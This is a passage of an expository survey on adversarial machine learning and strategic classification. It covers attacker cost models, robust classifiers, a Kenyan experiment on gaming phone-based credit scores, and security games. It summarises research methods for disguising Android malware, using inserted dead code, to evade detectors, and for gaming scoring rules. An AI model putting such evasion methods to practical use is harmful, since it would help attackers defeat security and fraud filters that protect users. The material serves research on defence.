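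The mathematics usually deals with a list of features, but the attacker has to change an actual email or program. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) studies this gap. A classifier's features are easy to compute from a phone app, but there may be no way to work backwards from a desired list of features to a working app.

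They identify four kinds of limit on the attacker. The attacker needs a way to make the change. The altered app must still do its harmful work, and it must look plausible to a person who inspects it. The change must also survive any cleanup before classification, such as the removal of code that never runs. Two apps may meet these conditions when no app between them does, so the set of possible attacks can be in separate pieces, in which case it is not convex.

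Adding one feature to an app often adds others. If the attacker inserts a function call, the app may also need the function's inputs and other code it depends on, which can add more features to the classifier's input. Pierazzi and colleagues call these *side-effect features*. They can make the app look more or less suspicious, and the attacker generally can't calculate the effect in advance.

If no permitted change to an app's features would fool the classifier, no real app will fool it either. But if some permitted change would fool it, the attacker can be sure of building an app with those features only if they know how to produce every permitted combination of features.

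Pierazzi and colleagues tested an attack on about 170,000 Android apps from 2017 and 2018, of which 17,625 were malware. They cut working code out of harmless apps and inserted it into malware, behind conditions that are never true, so the new code never runs. The attacker knew everything about the classifier. After the change, all the malware that the classifier had caught got past it, excluding apps that crashed the editing software. The attack was equally successful against a hardened classifier designed to force attackers to change more features. Producing a disguised app took a few minutes on average.

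The distance between a modified app and the original is a poor measure of the attacker's effort. Once the attacker has a tool for inserting code, adding more features takes little extra work, even if the app ends up far from the original. Removing a single permission would be a much smaller change, but it could make the malware useless if it needs that permission to read the victim's messages. The attack also takes a lot of work beforehand, because the attacker has to collect up to five pieces of harmless code for each of 500 features. These can be reused on any number of apps until the classifier changes substantially. Pierazzi and colleagues conclude that "adversarial-malware as a service" is a realistic threat.

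More recent work on tabular data addresses part of this problem. *CaFA* automatically extracts a database's rules and requires altered entries to obey them. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) uses *CaFA* to compare neural networks with kernel machines, which classify an item by its similarity to known examples. The kernel machines withstood the attacks better on phishing and bank marketing data, but a neural network did better on a third dataset, Adult. The rules exclude impossible records, but they don't specify how much each change costs the attacker. *CaFA* reduces the attacker's effort by changing few entries and changing them only slightly, so it still measures effort as distance.

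### What the extra realism costs

Under suitable convexity conditions, a game can have exactly one equilibrium, and some attackers' responses can be calculated with a formula. Methods that don't require convexity lose some of these advantages.

| Method | Costs it can use | Guarantee | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed-integer program | Any cost that the modeller can compute for a listed email | Best linear filter against the listed emails | Dozens of features |
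| Retraining | Any, given a routine for the attacker's response | A ceiling on the loss, if the routine finds the true best response | Thousands of features |
| Transformation graph | Any set of prices for individual changes | Cheapest attack on a given classifier, if the estimate is never too high | Depends on the number of permitted changes |

When every change costs 1, many disguises tie for the lowest cost, and an attacker who minimises cost could choose any of them. The mixed-integer program also allows any of them, but it minimises the filter's errors, so its solution uses the one that is best for the provider. If a retraining routine returns only one of two disguises with the same cost, the retrained filter may still miss the other.

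In the Twitter test, searching imperfectly among the attacker's real options caused a much smaller error than describing those options wrongly. Kulynych and colleagues compared the true minimum cost with the distance to the boundary when features can vary freely. The true cost was up to 26 times higher for the basic attack and up to 486 times higher for the high-confidence one. Faster searches, with a weaker guarantee or none, found the true minimum in every basic attack and were never more than 1.2 times above it in the high-confidence ones. The test used one small dataset and an almost linear problem, so the faster searches may do worse elsewhere.

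The more flexible methods also require more information about the attacker. A squared-distance cost function needs only one number to set its scale, while a transformation graph needs a cost for every permitted change. Kulynych and colleagues could look up these costs because people openly sell likes and retweets.

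## What the defender loses when the assumed cost is wrong

A defender can build a filter as if attackers minimised cost without believing that they do. The assumption is then a decision about what to prepare for, and it is a good one if the filter works well against the attackers who turn up. This can happen even when the assumption is false, as with the police checkpoints, which work even if the smuggler takes a slower route. However, a small error in the assumed cost can make the filter work badly, even if attackers do minimise their actual cost.

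### How far an attacker can afford to go

Suppose getting past the filter is worth V to the attacker, and a change of size d costs k·dᵖ. The largest change worth making, which we can call the attacker's *reach*, is:

> (V/k)^(1/p)

Now suppose the provider overestimated the cost, and the true k is half the assumed value. In each row of this table, the provider expected a reach of 4.

| Shape of the cost | Expected reach | True reach |
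|---|---|---|
| p = ½ (each further unit costs less) | 4 | 16 |
| p = 1 (each unit costs the same) | 4 | 8 |
| p = 2 (squared distance) | 4 | 5.7 |
| p = 4 | 4 | 4.8 |

The same mistake doubles the reach if p is 1 but multiplies it by only about 1.41 if p is 2. Underestimating V by half has the same effect, because only the ratio V/k matters. A provider who assumes a squared distance because the formula is convenient, and then checks what happens if k is off by half, will find the filter fairly robust. That result depends on the squared distance, so if each unit of distance really costs the same, the filter is much less robust than the provider thinks.

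Errors can be worse with other cost functions. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2023), in *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs*, allow for costs that flatten out, such as log(1 + d), which they think may be more realistic in some cases. With a cost of k·log(1 + d), if the attacker's reach is 4, halving k raises it to 24. A fixed cost can also magnify errors. If success is worth 10, the attack has a fixed cost of 9 and each unit of change costs 0.25, the reach is 4, but it doubles to 8 if the fixed cost is really 8.

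### When a small error is enough

The harm from a wrong estimate of reach depends on how many people or emails are near the boundary. Suppose loan applicants with an honest score of 70 or more will repay, and everyone can inflate their score by up to 15 points. If the lender raises the pass mark to 85, everyone with an honest score of 70 or more can still pass and nobody else can, so the lender makes the same decisions as if nobody had cheated. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld prove that this works for linear classifiers in general if the defender knows how far people can raise their scores.

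If the lender is wrong about the 15 points, it will correct the pass mark by the wrong amount. Suppose all the good applicants have an honest score of 71 and all the bad ones 69. With a reach of 15, any pass mark above 84 and up to 86 separates them perfectly. With a reach of 10, the mark must be above 79 and at most 81. A lender who expects 15 when the reach is actually 10 rejects every good applicant, because they can get only to 81. If the lender expects 10 and the reach is actually 15, every bad applicant is accepted, because they can all get to 84.

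Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld prove that a population like this exists for any two cost functions that weight the features even slightly differently. So an estimate of the cost can come with a guarantee for every population only if it is exactly right. But a smaller error does this much damage only if the good and bad applicants are closer together. The theorem doesn't show that populations like this are common.

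Their second result concerns a more ordinary population, in which good and bad applicants are equally numerous and each group has a bell-shaped distribution with the same spread. If the two centres are four standard deviations apart, their formula gives these error rates:

| Error in the assumed reach (standard deviations) | Applicants misclassified |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% |
| 0.1 | 2.3% |
| 0.5 | 3.7% |
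| 1 | 8.0% |
| 2 | 25.0% |

Here a small error in the reach does almost no harm, but a small error in the cost can produce a large error in the reach, especially for features that cost little to change. Suppose acceptance is worth 1. If the lender thinks a feature costs 1 per unit to change and it really costs 0.95, the true reach is about 1.05 instead of 1. If the lender makes the same 0.05 error on a feature it thinks costs 0.10, the true reach is 20 instead of 10. Errors can also add up across features. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld show that as the number of features grows, the extra error rate can approach one half, which would make a nearly perfect classifier no better than a coin toss.

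A defence that withstands attackers with low costs also withstands those with higher costs, but assuming very low costs can cause more false alarms. If the lender assumes a reach of 20 when the true reach is 10, the pass mark is 90, and good applicants with honest scores between 70 and 80 can't pass.

These results assume that honest people inflate their scores too. Most senders of legitimate email, however, don't rewrite it to get past a filter, so a provider that makes its filter stricter to stop disguised spam will block some legitimate email even if it knows the spammers' costs exactly. If it overestimates how far spammers can disguise their messages, it will block even more.

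### Preparing for a range of costs

Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld look for the classifier whose worst result over a set of plausible costs is as good as possible. Suppose the lender knows only that the reach is between 10 and 20, that applicants are spread evenly over the scores, and that both kinds of mistake are equally bad. A pass mark of 85 admits applicants with honest scores above 75 if the reach is 10, or above 65 if it is 20. Either way, the lender misjudges applicants in a 5-point band. The cautious mark of 90 would risk misjudging those in a 10-point band. If the plausible range widens to between 5 and 25, the best mark is still 85, but the worst-case band doubles to 10 points.

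With many features, a defender can't test every combination of costs. But in Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld's model, the cost affects a given linear classifier's performance only through one number, the most that anyone can raise their score. Their algorithm finds the most damaging value of this number, adjusts the classifier's weights to do better against it, and repeats. To make the problem convex, they replace the error count with a smoother loss that is never below it, and add a penalty proportional to the most anyone can raise their score. The gap between the result and the best possible one then shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of rounds.

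The work is entirely theoretical, so it doesn't show how much accuracy this protection would sacrifice on real data. The guarantee covers only costs inside the chosen set. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld conjecture that performance would decline gradually if the true cost were slightly outside that set, but they leave the proof for future work. They still assume that people respond rationally to whatever their costs are.

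### When people miss the mark

Suppose instead that the lender knows the cost but people don't respond to it exactly. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, examine what follows from assuming that they do. ("Microfoundations" are assumptions about individuals from which a modeller works out how a whole population will behave.)

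If everyone for whom passing is worth the effort raises their score exactly as far as needed, scores should pile up at the pass mark and leave a gap just below it. Jagadeesan and colleagues point to several cases where researchers found no such pattern. The distribution of American credit scores in 2003 looked continuous, although lenders commonly used a cutoff of 620. Restaurants' average ratings on Yelp showed no significant jump at the points where the site rounds up to the next half star, although restaurants can gain from fake reviews.

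New York's high school exit exam scores showed jumps at the pass marks because teachers were raising scores that fell just short. The jumps disappeared after grading reforms in 2012. Teachers knew the rule and could control the score exactly, which students could not do.

Differences in people's costs don't explain the missing pile-ups, because they affect who moves but not the cutoff those people aim for. A model in which people only roughly minimise cost allows them to overshoot the cutoff but never to fall short of it. The credit data are weaker evidence than they look, since Jagadeesan and colleagues acknowledge that lenders may have used different cutoffs and other information. None of these examples involves a criminal attacker. A spammer who can test emails against the filter and edit them at will may be more like the teachers than the students.

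Exact responses also make retraining unstable. Suppose applicants with honest scores above 70 are more likely than not to repay. The pass mark is 80, and applicants can raise their scores by up to 15 points, though a few never do. Everyone else with an honest score between 65 and 80 has moved up to 80, so only those few remain between 70 and 80. Most of them would repay, so the lender lowers the mark to 70. People with honest scores from 55 to 70 then move up to 70, and the lender has to raise the mark again.

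Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that in a one-feature model like this, no pass mark is stable if some randomly chosen people never respond and everyone else responds exactly. A stable mark exists if everyone responds. In their simulations, the mark swung widely even when very few people failed to respond. The least-cost assumption can therefore be true of nearly everyone and still lead to a wrong prediction about whether retraining will reach a stable mark.

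Their alternative is *noisy response*. Each person aims for the pass mark plus a random error, as if they had misread it, and makes the least costly change that would reach that target. Some people overshoot the mark and others fall short, but nobody spends more than acceptance is worth. This removes the pile-up and the empty stretch, and a stable mark exists again, at least in the sense that no small adjustment would improve it. If the errors have a standard deviation of 5 points, moving the mark by 1 point changes the distribution of scores by at most 10%.

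The optimal pass mark is also lower when response is noisy. Under mild conditions, exact response gives the highest optimal mark of all the models in which people never spend more than acceptance is worth and never lose out when the mark falls. It therefore imposes the highest average cost on good applicants. In the earlier example, a mark of 85 is optimal only if every good applicant with a score of 70 reliably gains the other 15 points. In simulations, the optimal mark fell as people's errors grew and as more people failed to respond.

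A lender who adopts this model has to estimate the size of the errors. Jagadeesan and colleagues suggest using surveys, and prove a limit on how much a wrong estimate can raise the lender's error rate. With one feature, the limit is 46 percentage points if the lender overestimates the standard deviation by 10%. This limit is loose, so the actual increase may be far smaller.

### Other attackers to prepare for

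A defender can also prepare for a budget-bounded attacker, which protects against every attack within the budget, whether or not it is the cheapest. But the defender still has to know how much changes cost the attacker. The attacker's reach is (B/k)^(1/p), the same formula with the budget B in place of V, so an error in k does the same harm as before. The defence can be too cautious if few attackers spend their whole budget on doing damage, and too lax if some targets are worth more than the budget. Kireev and colleagues found both problems when they trained classifiers against cost-bounded attackers.

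Roussillon and Loiseau (2021), in *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings Under Uncertainty*, extend the game that Dritsoula and colleagues studied to several types of attacker. The defender knows what each type gains from each behaviour if undetected and loses if detected, but not which type it is facing. It sets a ceiling Gᵢ on the average profit of each type i. To hold type i to its ceiling, the defender must flag a behaviour with probability at least:

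> (gain if undetected − Gᵢ) / (gain if undetected + loss if detected)

Suppose a professional fraudster gains 100 from some behaviour if undetected and loses 50 if caught, while an amateur gains 60 if undetected and loses nothing if caught. To keep the professional's average gain within a ceiling of 40, the defender has to flag the behaviour 40% of the time. To keep the amateur's within a ceiling of 30, it has to flag it 50% of the time. It therefore flags the behaviour 50% of the time, and the professional gains only 25 on average. If the professional actually loses nothing when caught, the average gain is 50, which is above the ceiling of 40.

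The best ceilings balance the attackers' profits against the cost of false alarms. Each type has only one ceiling, so the defender can find the ceilings from a labelled sample without knowing how common each type is or how ordinary users behave. The method assumes that the defender loses whatever the attacker gains.

Roussillon and Loiseau illustrate the method with 284,807 card transactions from September 2013. Their simulated fraudster gains the transaction's amount if it gets through and nothing otherwise, and blocking an honest transaction costs the bank a fixed share of its amount. The bank flags a €700 transaction about 90% of the time when that share is 0.6%, but only about 10% of the time when it is 7.4%. By the formula, these rates imply ceilings of roughly €70 and €630. The example has only one type of attacker, so it doesn't test how well the method handles uncertainty about types.

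Rios Insua, Rios and Banks proposed adversarial risk analysis in 2009. It puts probabilities on everything the defender doesn't know about the attacker. Naveiro and colleagues used it to build their spam filter, and *Protecting from Malware Obfuscation Attacks through Adversarial Risk Analysis* (2019) applies it to disguised malware. In *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (2020), Banks, Gallego and colleagues distinguish uncertainty about outcomes, about the opponent's preferences, beliefs and resources, and about how the opponent makes decisions.

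The last kind lets a provider treat the least-cost assumption as uncertain. In the first table of rewordings above, a least-cost spammer misspells the product's name, a utility-maximising one rewrites the pitch, and a budget-bounded one writes separate texts. A provider who gives these spammers probabilities of 30%, 50% and 20% can prepare for all three emails in those proportions. The provider can also be unsure about costs. If the cost of rewriting the pitch is equally likely to be anything from 3 to 9, there is a 50% chance that the utility-maximising spammer prefers to misspell the name. The probabilities of the three emails then become 55%, 25% and 20%.

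This approach averages over the possibilities, so it can accept a bad result in an unlikely case. Suppose the lender thinks there is a 90% chance that the reach is 10 and a 10% chance that it is 20. With a mark of 80, the lender misjudges nobody in the first case and a 10-point band in the second, an average of 1 point. With the worst-case mark of 85, the lender misjudges a 5-point band in both cases. The mark of 80 does better on average but gives the lender no protection if the 10% estimate is wrong.

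Banks and colleagues criticise standard game theory for finding "pessimistic and expensive solutions", because it assumes the opponent will do as much damage as possible. They concede that none of their criticisms is decisive, and that their own methods take significant effort. To predict a spammer, a provider needs to know what the spammer believes about the filter, which may depend on what the spammer thinks the provider expects. The analyst has to stop this chain of reasoning somewhere, and Banks and colleagues cite experiments in which people rarely reasoned more than two steps ahead.

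| Attacker model | What the defender must know | What it protects against | Too cautious if | Too lax if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One least-cost attacker | The exact cost and the value of success | The predicted attack | Changes cost more than expected | Changes cost less, or attackers pay for extra change |
| Budget-bounded attacker | The budget and the cost | Any attack within the budget | Few attackers use the whole budget | Some targets justify a larger budget |
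| Worst case over a set of costs | A set that contains the true cost | Rational responses under any cost in the set | The set is too wide | The true cost is outside the set |
| Several types of attacker | Each type's gains and losses | The listed types, on average | The defender overestimates how common the most dangerous type is | A type is missing, or the defender overestimates its losses |
| Adversarial risk analysis | Probabilities for the attacker's costs, gains, beliefs and way of choosing | Likely attackers, on average | The defender gives too much weight to dangerous attackers | The defender gives too little weight to the real one |

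### Learning the cost from behaviour

A defender who can frequently change the classifier may be able to learn how attackers respond. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld review several methods that do this, but note that their guarantees cover the total loss over many rounds, not the loss in any single round. That may be enough for a spam filter, where one bad day is tolerable, but not for a regulator who gets only one attempt.

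Roussillon and Loiseau give one such method. The defender lowers the ceiling for a type of attacker whenever that type attacks. When a legitimate item arrives that the defender had some chance of flagging, the defender raises a ceiling to reduce false alarms. The defender must find out afterwards what type each attacker was. The defender learns how strict to be, but takes each type's gains and losses as given.

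Jagadeesan and colleagues show that a defender can save effort by studying only people near the boundary, since nobody else would gain by crossing it. In their one-feature model, the number of observations needed is proportional to the square of the share of people who are close enough. If that share is a tenth, the defender needs about a hundredth as many.

But the defender can't infer the shape of the cost from the largest change attackers make at a single target value. A maximum of 4 units fits every row of the table at the start of this section. To tell the rows apart, the defender needs to see how that maximum changes with the target's value. If attackers go up to 8 units for a target worth twice as much, the cost is probably linear, and if they stop at 5.7, it is probably quadratic. Even this inference assumes that they stop only when the total cost of a larger change would exceed the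 target's value.

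## Experiments with people paid to beat a rule

Defenders rarely know what each success is worth to a real attacker. Experimenters can set that value, vary it at random and measure how people respond. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) reports such an experiment, run in 2019 and early 2020 with 1,557 smartphone owners in Kenya.

Participants installed an app that recorded how they used their phones. It imitated the apps of Kenyan digital lenders, which use such records to decide who gets a loan. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making real loans, so they paid small rewards instead. They divided the weeks into three kinds:

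- In a control week, the participant got a flat payment and didn't have to do anything for it.
- In a simple week, the participant earned money for one behaviour, such as 3 shillings for each text sent in the evening. (A shilling was worth about one US cent.) The rate varied at random, and a few challenges charged for the behaviour instead of rewarding it.
- In a complex week, the participant could earn up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, if the app guessed that they were, say, a high earner.

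The control and simple weeks gave the researchers data for estimating costs. The complex weeks, which came last, tested rules built on those estimates.

### A cost for each behaviour

The researchers assumed a quadratic cost, so the best response to a payment is to change the behaviour by the payment divided by the cost. If a payment of 1 cent per text led to 20 extra texts a week, the cost would be 0.05. The online appendix to Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) lists estimates for 64 behaviours. The last column here follows from the costs.

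| Behaviour | Estimated cost | Weekly increase at 1 cent per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Sending a text | 0.035 | 29 |
| Receiving a text | 0.037 | 27 |
| Making a call | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Receiving a call | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Texting one more person | 5.45 | 0.2 |
| Plugging the phone in to charge | 9.39 | 0.1 |
| Adding a second to the average evening call | 19,761 | 0.00005 |

The order is plausible, since texts are cheaper than calls and making a call takes less arranging than receiving one. Just under half of the 64 costs are below 10, but the highest is 184 billion, for spending one more percentage point of the week within half a kilometre of the study's office. That can't be a literal price. The estimation method is biased towards high costs unless the data show otherwise, so such a large figure probably means that the payments had no detectable effect. The costs are also in different units, so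 the cost of a second of average call length isn't comparable to the cost of a text.

The high estimates are unstable too. Björkegren and colleagues made preliminary estimates during the experiment and revised them afterwards, when they found that their algorithm had stopped at a local optimum. The cost of sending a text stayed at 0.035, but the cost of lengthening the average evening call rose from 19 to 19,761. They describe the two sets of estimates as similar, which is true only of the low-cost behaviours. Fortunately, a defender most needs accurate estimates for those behaviours.

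The estimated costs also include more than money and effort, because they measure how much payment it takes to change people's behaviour, whatever holds them back. If half the participants had ignored their messages, the average response would have halved and the estimated cost would have doubled. The estimates are good enough for predicting the response to the same kind of payment, but they can't show whether people minimise cost, because the researchers calculated them by assuming that people respond optimally.

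By the model's estimate, a participant at the 90th percentile of ability found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as one at the 10th. Participants who said they had advanced technical skills found it about 9% easier than the rest.

Paying for one behaviour could also affect another. When participants earned money for missed incoming calls, they sent about four more texts for each cent of payment, perhaps asking people to ring them. The full model allows for such effects, but only about 5% of them were statistically significant, roughly what chance alone would produce. Björkegren and colleagues therefore set them all to zero.

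### Does twice the payment produce twice the change?

With a quadratic cost, doubling the payment doubles the change. If the cost grew as the cube of the change, doubling the payment would multiply the change by about 1.4. If it grew as the change to the power of 1.5, doubling the payment would quadruple the change.

Björkegren and colleagues tested the assumption of quadratic costs by putting the different behaviours on a common scale and pooling about 179,000 observations, each covering one behaviour of one person in one week. The average response was close to linear. People reacted less to penalties than to rewards, although few participants faced large penalties. The researchers call quadratic costs "a reasonable (if imperfect) approximation in our setting".

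The average response can follow a straight line even if no individual's response does. For example, ten people might each send 50 extra texts once the payment reaches a personal threshold, with thresholds of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 cents. Each person's response would be a single jump, as it would be with a fixed cost, but the average would rise by 5 texts for each extra cent. The test therefore supports using a quadratic cost to predict how a crowd behaves, but gives less support for using one when a provider faces a single large spammer.

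Some ways of beating the app clearly don't have quadratic costs. An earlier version of the paper, *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (2023), describes how somebody could increase the number of strangers they speak to by dialling random numbers and hanging up when a person answers. Each such call costs about as much as the last. In a survey accompanying the experiment, one respondent proposed ringing a friend and leaving the line open all day if the reward was per second. Starting the call takes some effort, but each further second uses only airtime.

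Participants could earn at most $10 in a week, too little to justify a large upfront investment of time or money, and the researchers chose which behaviours earned rewards. Real lenders face people with more to gain. Björkegren and colleagues cite a 2015 Bloomberg report about a fraudster who spent several months studying a lender's loan approvals with 30 SIM cards, then took $30,000 in one day. A study of weekly rewards can't measure how much time and money that kind of preparation takes.

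### Rules tested on the people they judged

In the complex weeks, participants faced one of two scoring rules, each using at most three behaviours. The ordinary rule came from LASSO, a standard method that fits a weighted sum and drops the less useful features. It was based on the assumption that people would go on using their phones as before. The robust rule used the estimated costs to account for how people would respond.

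The ordinary rule for income added 0.625 cents for each call made and 0.065 for each text received, and took off 0.395 for each text sent. High earners tended to send fewer texts, but other people can easily text less to look like high earners. With a cost of 0.035, the model predicts that a typical person would send about 11 fewer texts a week. The robust rule took off only 0.107 per text sent, which implies about 3 fewer. It also took off 0.121 for each text in the evening and no longer counted texts received separately.

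Some participants saw the rule and a calculator that showed what they would earn. Others knew only what the app was trying to guess. When participants could see the rule, 75% of the estimated changes in behaviour across all the complex challenges went in the rewarded direction, though only 17% did so by a statistically significant amount. When the rule was secret, 61% went in the wrong direction. People evidently wanted to beat the secret rule but often misjudged what would help. Least-cost models in which attackers know the filter leave out these mistakes.

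The next table combines all the challenges. The error is the root mean squared difference between what the rule paid and what it should have paid, given the person's true characteristics. The first two rows are predictions and the last two are results.

| | Ordinary rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted error if nobody changes behaviour | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Predicted error if people see the rule | $7.78 | $4.02 |
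| Actual error with the rule secret | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Actual error with the rule disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |

When the rules were disclosed, the robust rule's error was 11% smaller than the ordinary rule's, a difference unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.021). When the rules were secret, the difference was small and uncertain. Disclosing the ordinary rule raised its error by 23%, but switching to the robust rule at the same time would have limited the rise to 9.3%. In the income challenge alone, the disclosed robust rule also had a smaller error ($3.48 against $3.68), but there were too few observations to rule out chance.

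The model predicted the robust rule's error much better than the ordinary rule's. It predicted that disclosure would raise the ordinary rule's error by $4.12, but the actual rise was 86 cents. The preliminary cost estimates would have predicted an error of $5.83, closer to the actual $4.64 than the prediction from the final estimates. The cost estimates therefore helped to build a better rule even though they greatly overstated how badly the ordinary rule would do. Björkegren and colleagues suggest that a defender may not need precise costs, as long as the rule avoids relying on behaviours that are easy to manipulate.

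Björkegren and colleagues preferred challenges for which the two rules differed substantially, so the robust rule's average advantage may be larger than it would be for challenges chosen at random. Some participants had also helped to train the model in the simple weeks, but when the researchers left out anyone who had been paid to change a behaviour that the rule used, the advantage was about the same ($4.11, compared with $4.68 in the full sample).

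### Why differences between people matter

Manipulation does damage largely because people differ in how much they do it. A lender can adjust for extra calls if everyone makes the same number of them. But if one person makes ten extra calls and another makes none, the lender can't tell someone manipulating heavily from someone who normally makes a lot of calls.

Björkegren and colleagues compared how well different versions of their model ranked the rules by their actual error. On disclosed rules, a version without unexplained differences in people's ability to manipulate did about as badly as assuming that nobody would respond. Adding a moderate amount of this variation improved the ranking a lot, but adding too much made it worse again. A model that gives everyone the same cost and predicts one exact response would miss most of the error caused by manipulation.

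The researchers set the amount of variation partly by judgement. They first chose a value large enough to make the two rules differ, checked it against early results and mostly kept it. After the experiment, they set the final value so that the revised model would give rules similar to those they had already used.

### Asking people what manipulation costs

An experiment like this is expensive, so Björkegren and colleagues also tried a survey. They asked 158 online workers and 13 experts to predict how Kenyan smartphone owners would respond to payments. For example, if a typical person sends 55 texts a week, how many would they send when paid 2 cents per text? Each answer implies an estimate of how costly it is for people to change that behavior.

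The correlation between the implied and measured costs was only 0.30. Björkegren and colleagues say that respondents generally guessed too low, but for the behaviours that the final rules used, the guesses were too high. The survey put the cost of sending a text at 3.8, about a hundred times the measured figure, and the cost of making a call at 5.4, compared with a measured 0.48. Respondents also barely distinguished between texts and calls, although the measured costs differ more than tenfold. Part of the problem is that the researchers averaged the implied costs, so a few people who expected no response at all could raise the figure a great deal.

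Even these poor estimates had some use. The researchers built rules from them and simulated the results using the measured costs. They also simulated a cruder remedy, an ordinary rule limited to the half of the behaviours that were hardest to change. These are the predicted errors with the rules disclosed.

| Rule | Income | Intelligence test score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | $3.876 | $4.988 |
| Ordinary, hardest half of behaviours only | $3.602 | $4.991 |
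| Robust, costs from the survey | $3.644 | $4.989 |
| Robust, measured costs | $3.591 | $4.975 |

For income, the survey costs produced about four-fifths of the improvement that the measured costs did, and the crude remedy produced nearly all of it. For intelligence, none of them made much difference. If the model is right, knowing roughly which behaviours are easy to fake may help nearly as much as knowing the exact cost of faking each one. But these results come from simulations, and the same model overestimated how much manipulation affected the ordinary rule in practice.

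### Choosing well but not perfectly

In laboratory security games, people choose a target rather than deciding how much to change, as the Kenyan participants did. A typical game shows several gates, each with a reward for getting through, a penalty for getting caught and a probability that a guard is there. The defender has already committed to the guard probabilities, so this is a Stackelberg game with a person in the attacker's role. The game has no transformation cost, and the closest equivalent is the expected loss from getting caught.

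Exact best response predicts that everyone picks the gate with the highest expected payoff. *Quantal response* predicts that people pick better gates more often, but not always. If gate i has an expected payoff of Uᵢ, the probability of choosing it is:

> e^(λUᵢ) / (e^(λU₁) + e^(λU₂) + … + e^(λUₙ))

The number λ measures how closely people follow the payoffs. When λ is zero, they choose at random, and as λ grows, their choices approach exact best response. Here are the predictions for three invented gates.

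| Gate | Expected payoff | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 33% | 55% | 71% | 95% |
| B | 2 | 33% | 33% | 26% | 5% |
| C | 0 | 33% | 12% | 4% | Under 1% |

Here people misjudge or disregard differences in payoff, so they make more mistakes when the difference is small than when it is large. In the related noisy response that Jagadeesan and colleagues use, people instead misjudge where the pass mark is.

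Such mistakes can hurt a defender who expects exact responses. Suppose the guards' schedule makes one gate worth 2 to the attacker and another worth 1.9. The defender loses 1 on average if the first is attacked and 10 if the second is. An exact attacker always picks the first, so the defender saves on guards by relying on a difference of 0.1 that people may hardly notice. With λ at 1, the attacker picks the second gate about 48% of the time, and the defender's average loss rises from 1 to about 5.3.

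Pita, Jain and colleagues (*Robust Solutions to Stackelberg Games*, 2010) designed defences for attackers who might choose any nearly optimal target and might misjudge how often guards are present. In games with human participants, these defences did better than one designed for attackers who always choose the best target. Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues (*Improving Resource Allocation Strategy Against Human Adversaries in Security Games*, 2011) fitted a quantal response model to people's choices and used it to build a defence that did better still.

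Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, questioned whether people calculate expected payoffs at all. Their *subjective-utility* version of quantal response replaces Uᵢ with a weighted sum:

> w₁ × (chance of a guard) + w₂ × (reward) + w₃ × (penalty)

The weights come from people's choices. An expected payoff uses the chance of a guard to scale the reward and the penalty, but this version weighs all three separately, so a participant can avoid a well-guarded gate however large its reward is. In experiments with 547 people and 11,102 games, a defence based on this version beat one that used no model of the attacker's behaviour. Nguyen and colleagues also tested security intelligence experts, who chose more rationally than online workers. Even against the experts, the new defence did better than one that assumed perfect rationality.

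These experiments are direct evidence against exact best response, at least when people choose quickly from a list for small sums. A criminal with more at stake might take longer to choose, ask for advice or use software. Players also see each target's value and the chance that it is guarded, which a real attacker would have to find out.

### Effort spent on the wrong feature

People can also misunderstand a rule and correctly choose the least costly way to beat the rule as they understand it. Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024) examine this in *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, which combines user studies with a model of people who misjudge a classifier's weights.

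Suppose a score gives one feature a weight of 0.9 and another a weight of 0.1, and changing either has the same quadratic cost. Someone who thinks the weights are 0.6 and 0.4 changes the features in the ratio 6 to 4. For the same rise in score, this costs about 27% more than the best response, which uses a ratio of 9 to 1. The person is still minimising cost given the weights they believe are correct, but an observer who knows the true weights would see only wasted effort.

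The user studies supported the idea that people respond to algorithms with such biases. In the model, people who misjudge the classifier's weights can help or harm the organisation that uses it. They may waste effort and fall short of the pass mark, but they may also put that effort into changing a feature that the organisation would rather they didn't change. A defender therefore can't assume that less rational attackers are always less harmful.

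Experiments on simulated computer networks come closer to real attacks. In *The Tularosa Study* (2019), Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues asked more than 130 professional red-teamers, whom organisations hire to attack their own systems, to attack such a network. They varied whether it contained decoys and whether the participants knew that it might. Unlike participants who pick from a list of gates, the red-teamers had relevant skills and could choose their own methods. But the study tested the effects of deception and did not assign a cost to each action, so it can't show whether they chose the least costly attack.

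## Records of real attacks

The red-teamers in the Tularosa Study had the skills of real attackers, but they broke into a simulated network and had nothing to steal. Criminals choose their own targets, pay their own costs and keep the proceeds.

Attackers leave useful records when they break into computers through software flaws and when they disguise spam and fraudulent websites to get past automatic detectors.

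### Why attackers keep using old exploits

A *vulnerability* is a flaw that lets an outsider misuse a program, and an *exploit* is code that takes advantage of it. The program's maker fixes the flaw with a *patch*, which users eventually install. Writing a reliable exploit takes skilled work, but using it on one more machine costs almost nothing. For a mass attacker, an exploit is therefore mostly a fixed cost, which breaks convexity.

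*The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021) cites earlier evidence that attacks on the web used only about 100 of the 50,000 vulnerabilities in public databases. The paper's explanation is that an attacker won't write a new exploit while the old one still earns enough. Security standards, however, often require organisations to fix every severe vulnerability, as if attackers will eventually use them all.

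In an earlier version of the model, which Allodi and Massacci (2015) presented in *The Work-Averse Attacker Model*, an attacker switches to a new exploit only when it would bring in more, after the cost of writing it, than the old one still does. Suppose the old exploit still works on 60,000 machines, each worth 1 to the attacker, and a new one would work on 80,000 but cost 30,000 to write. The new exploit would net 50,000, so the attacker keeps the old one. Once patching has cut the old exploit's reach to 40,000 machines, the attacker switches.

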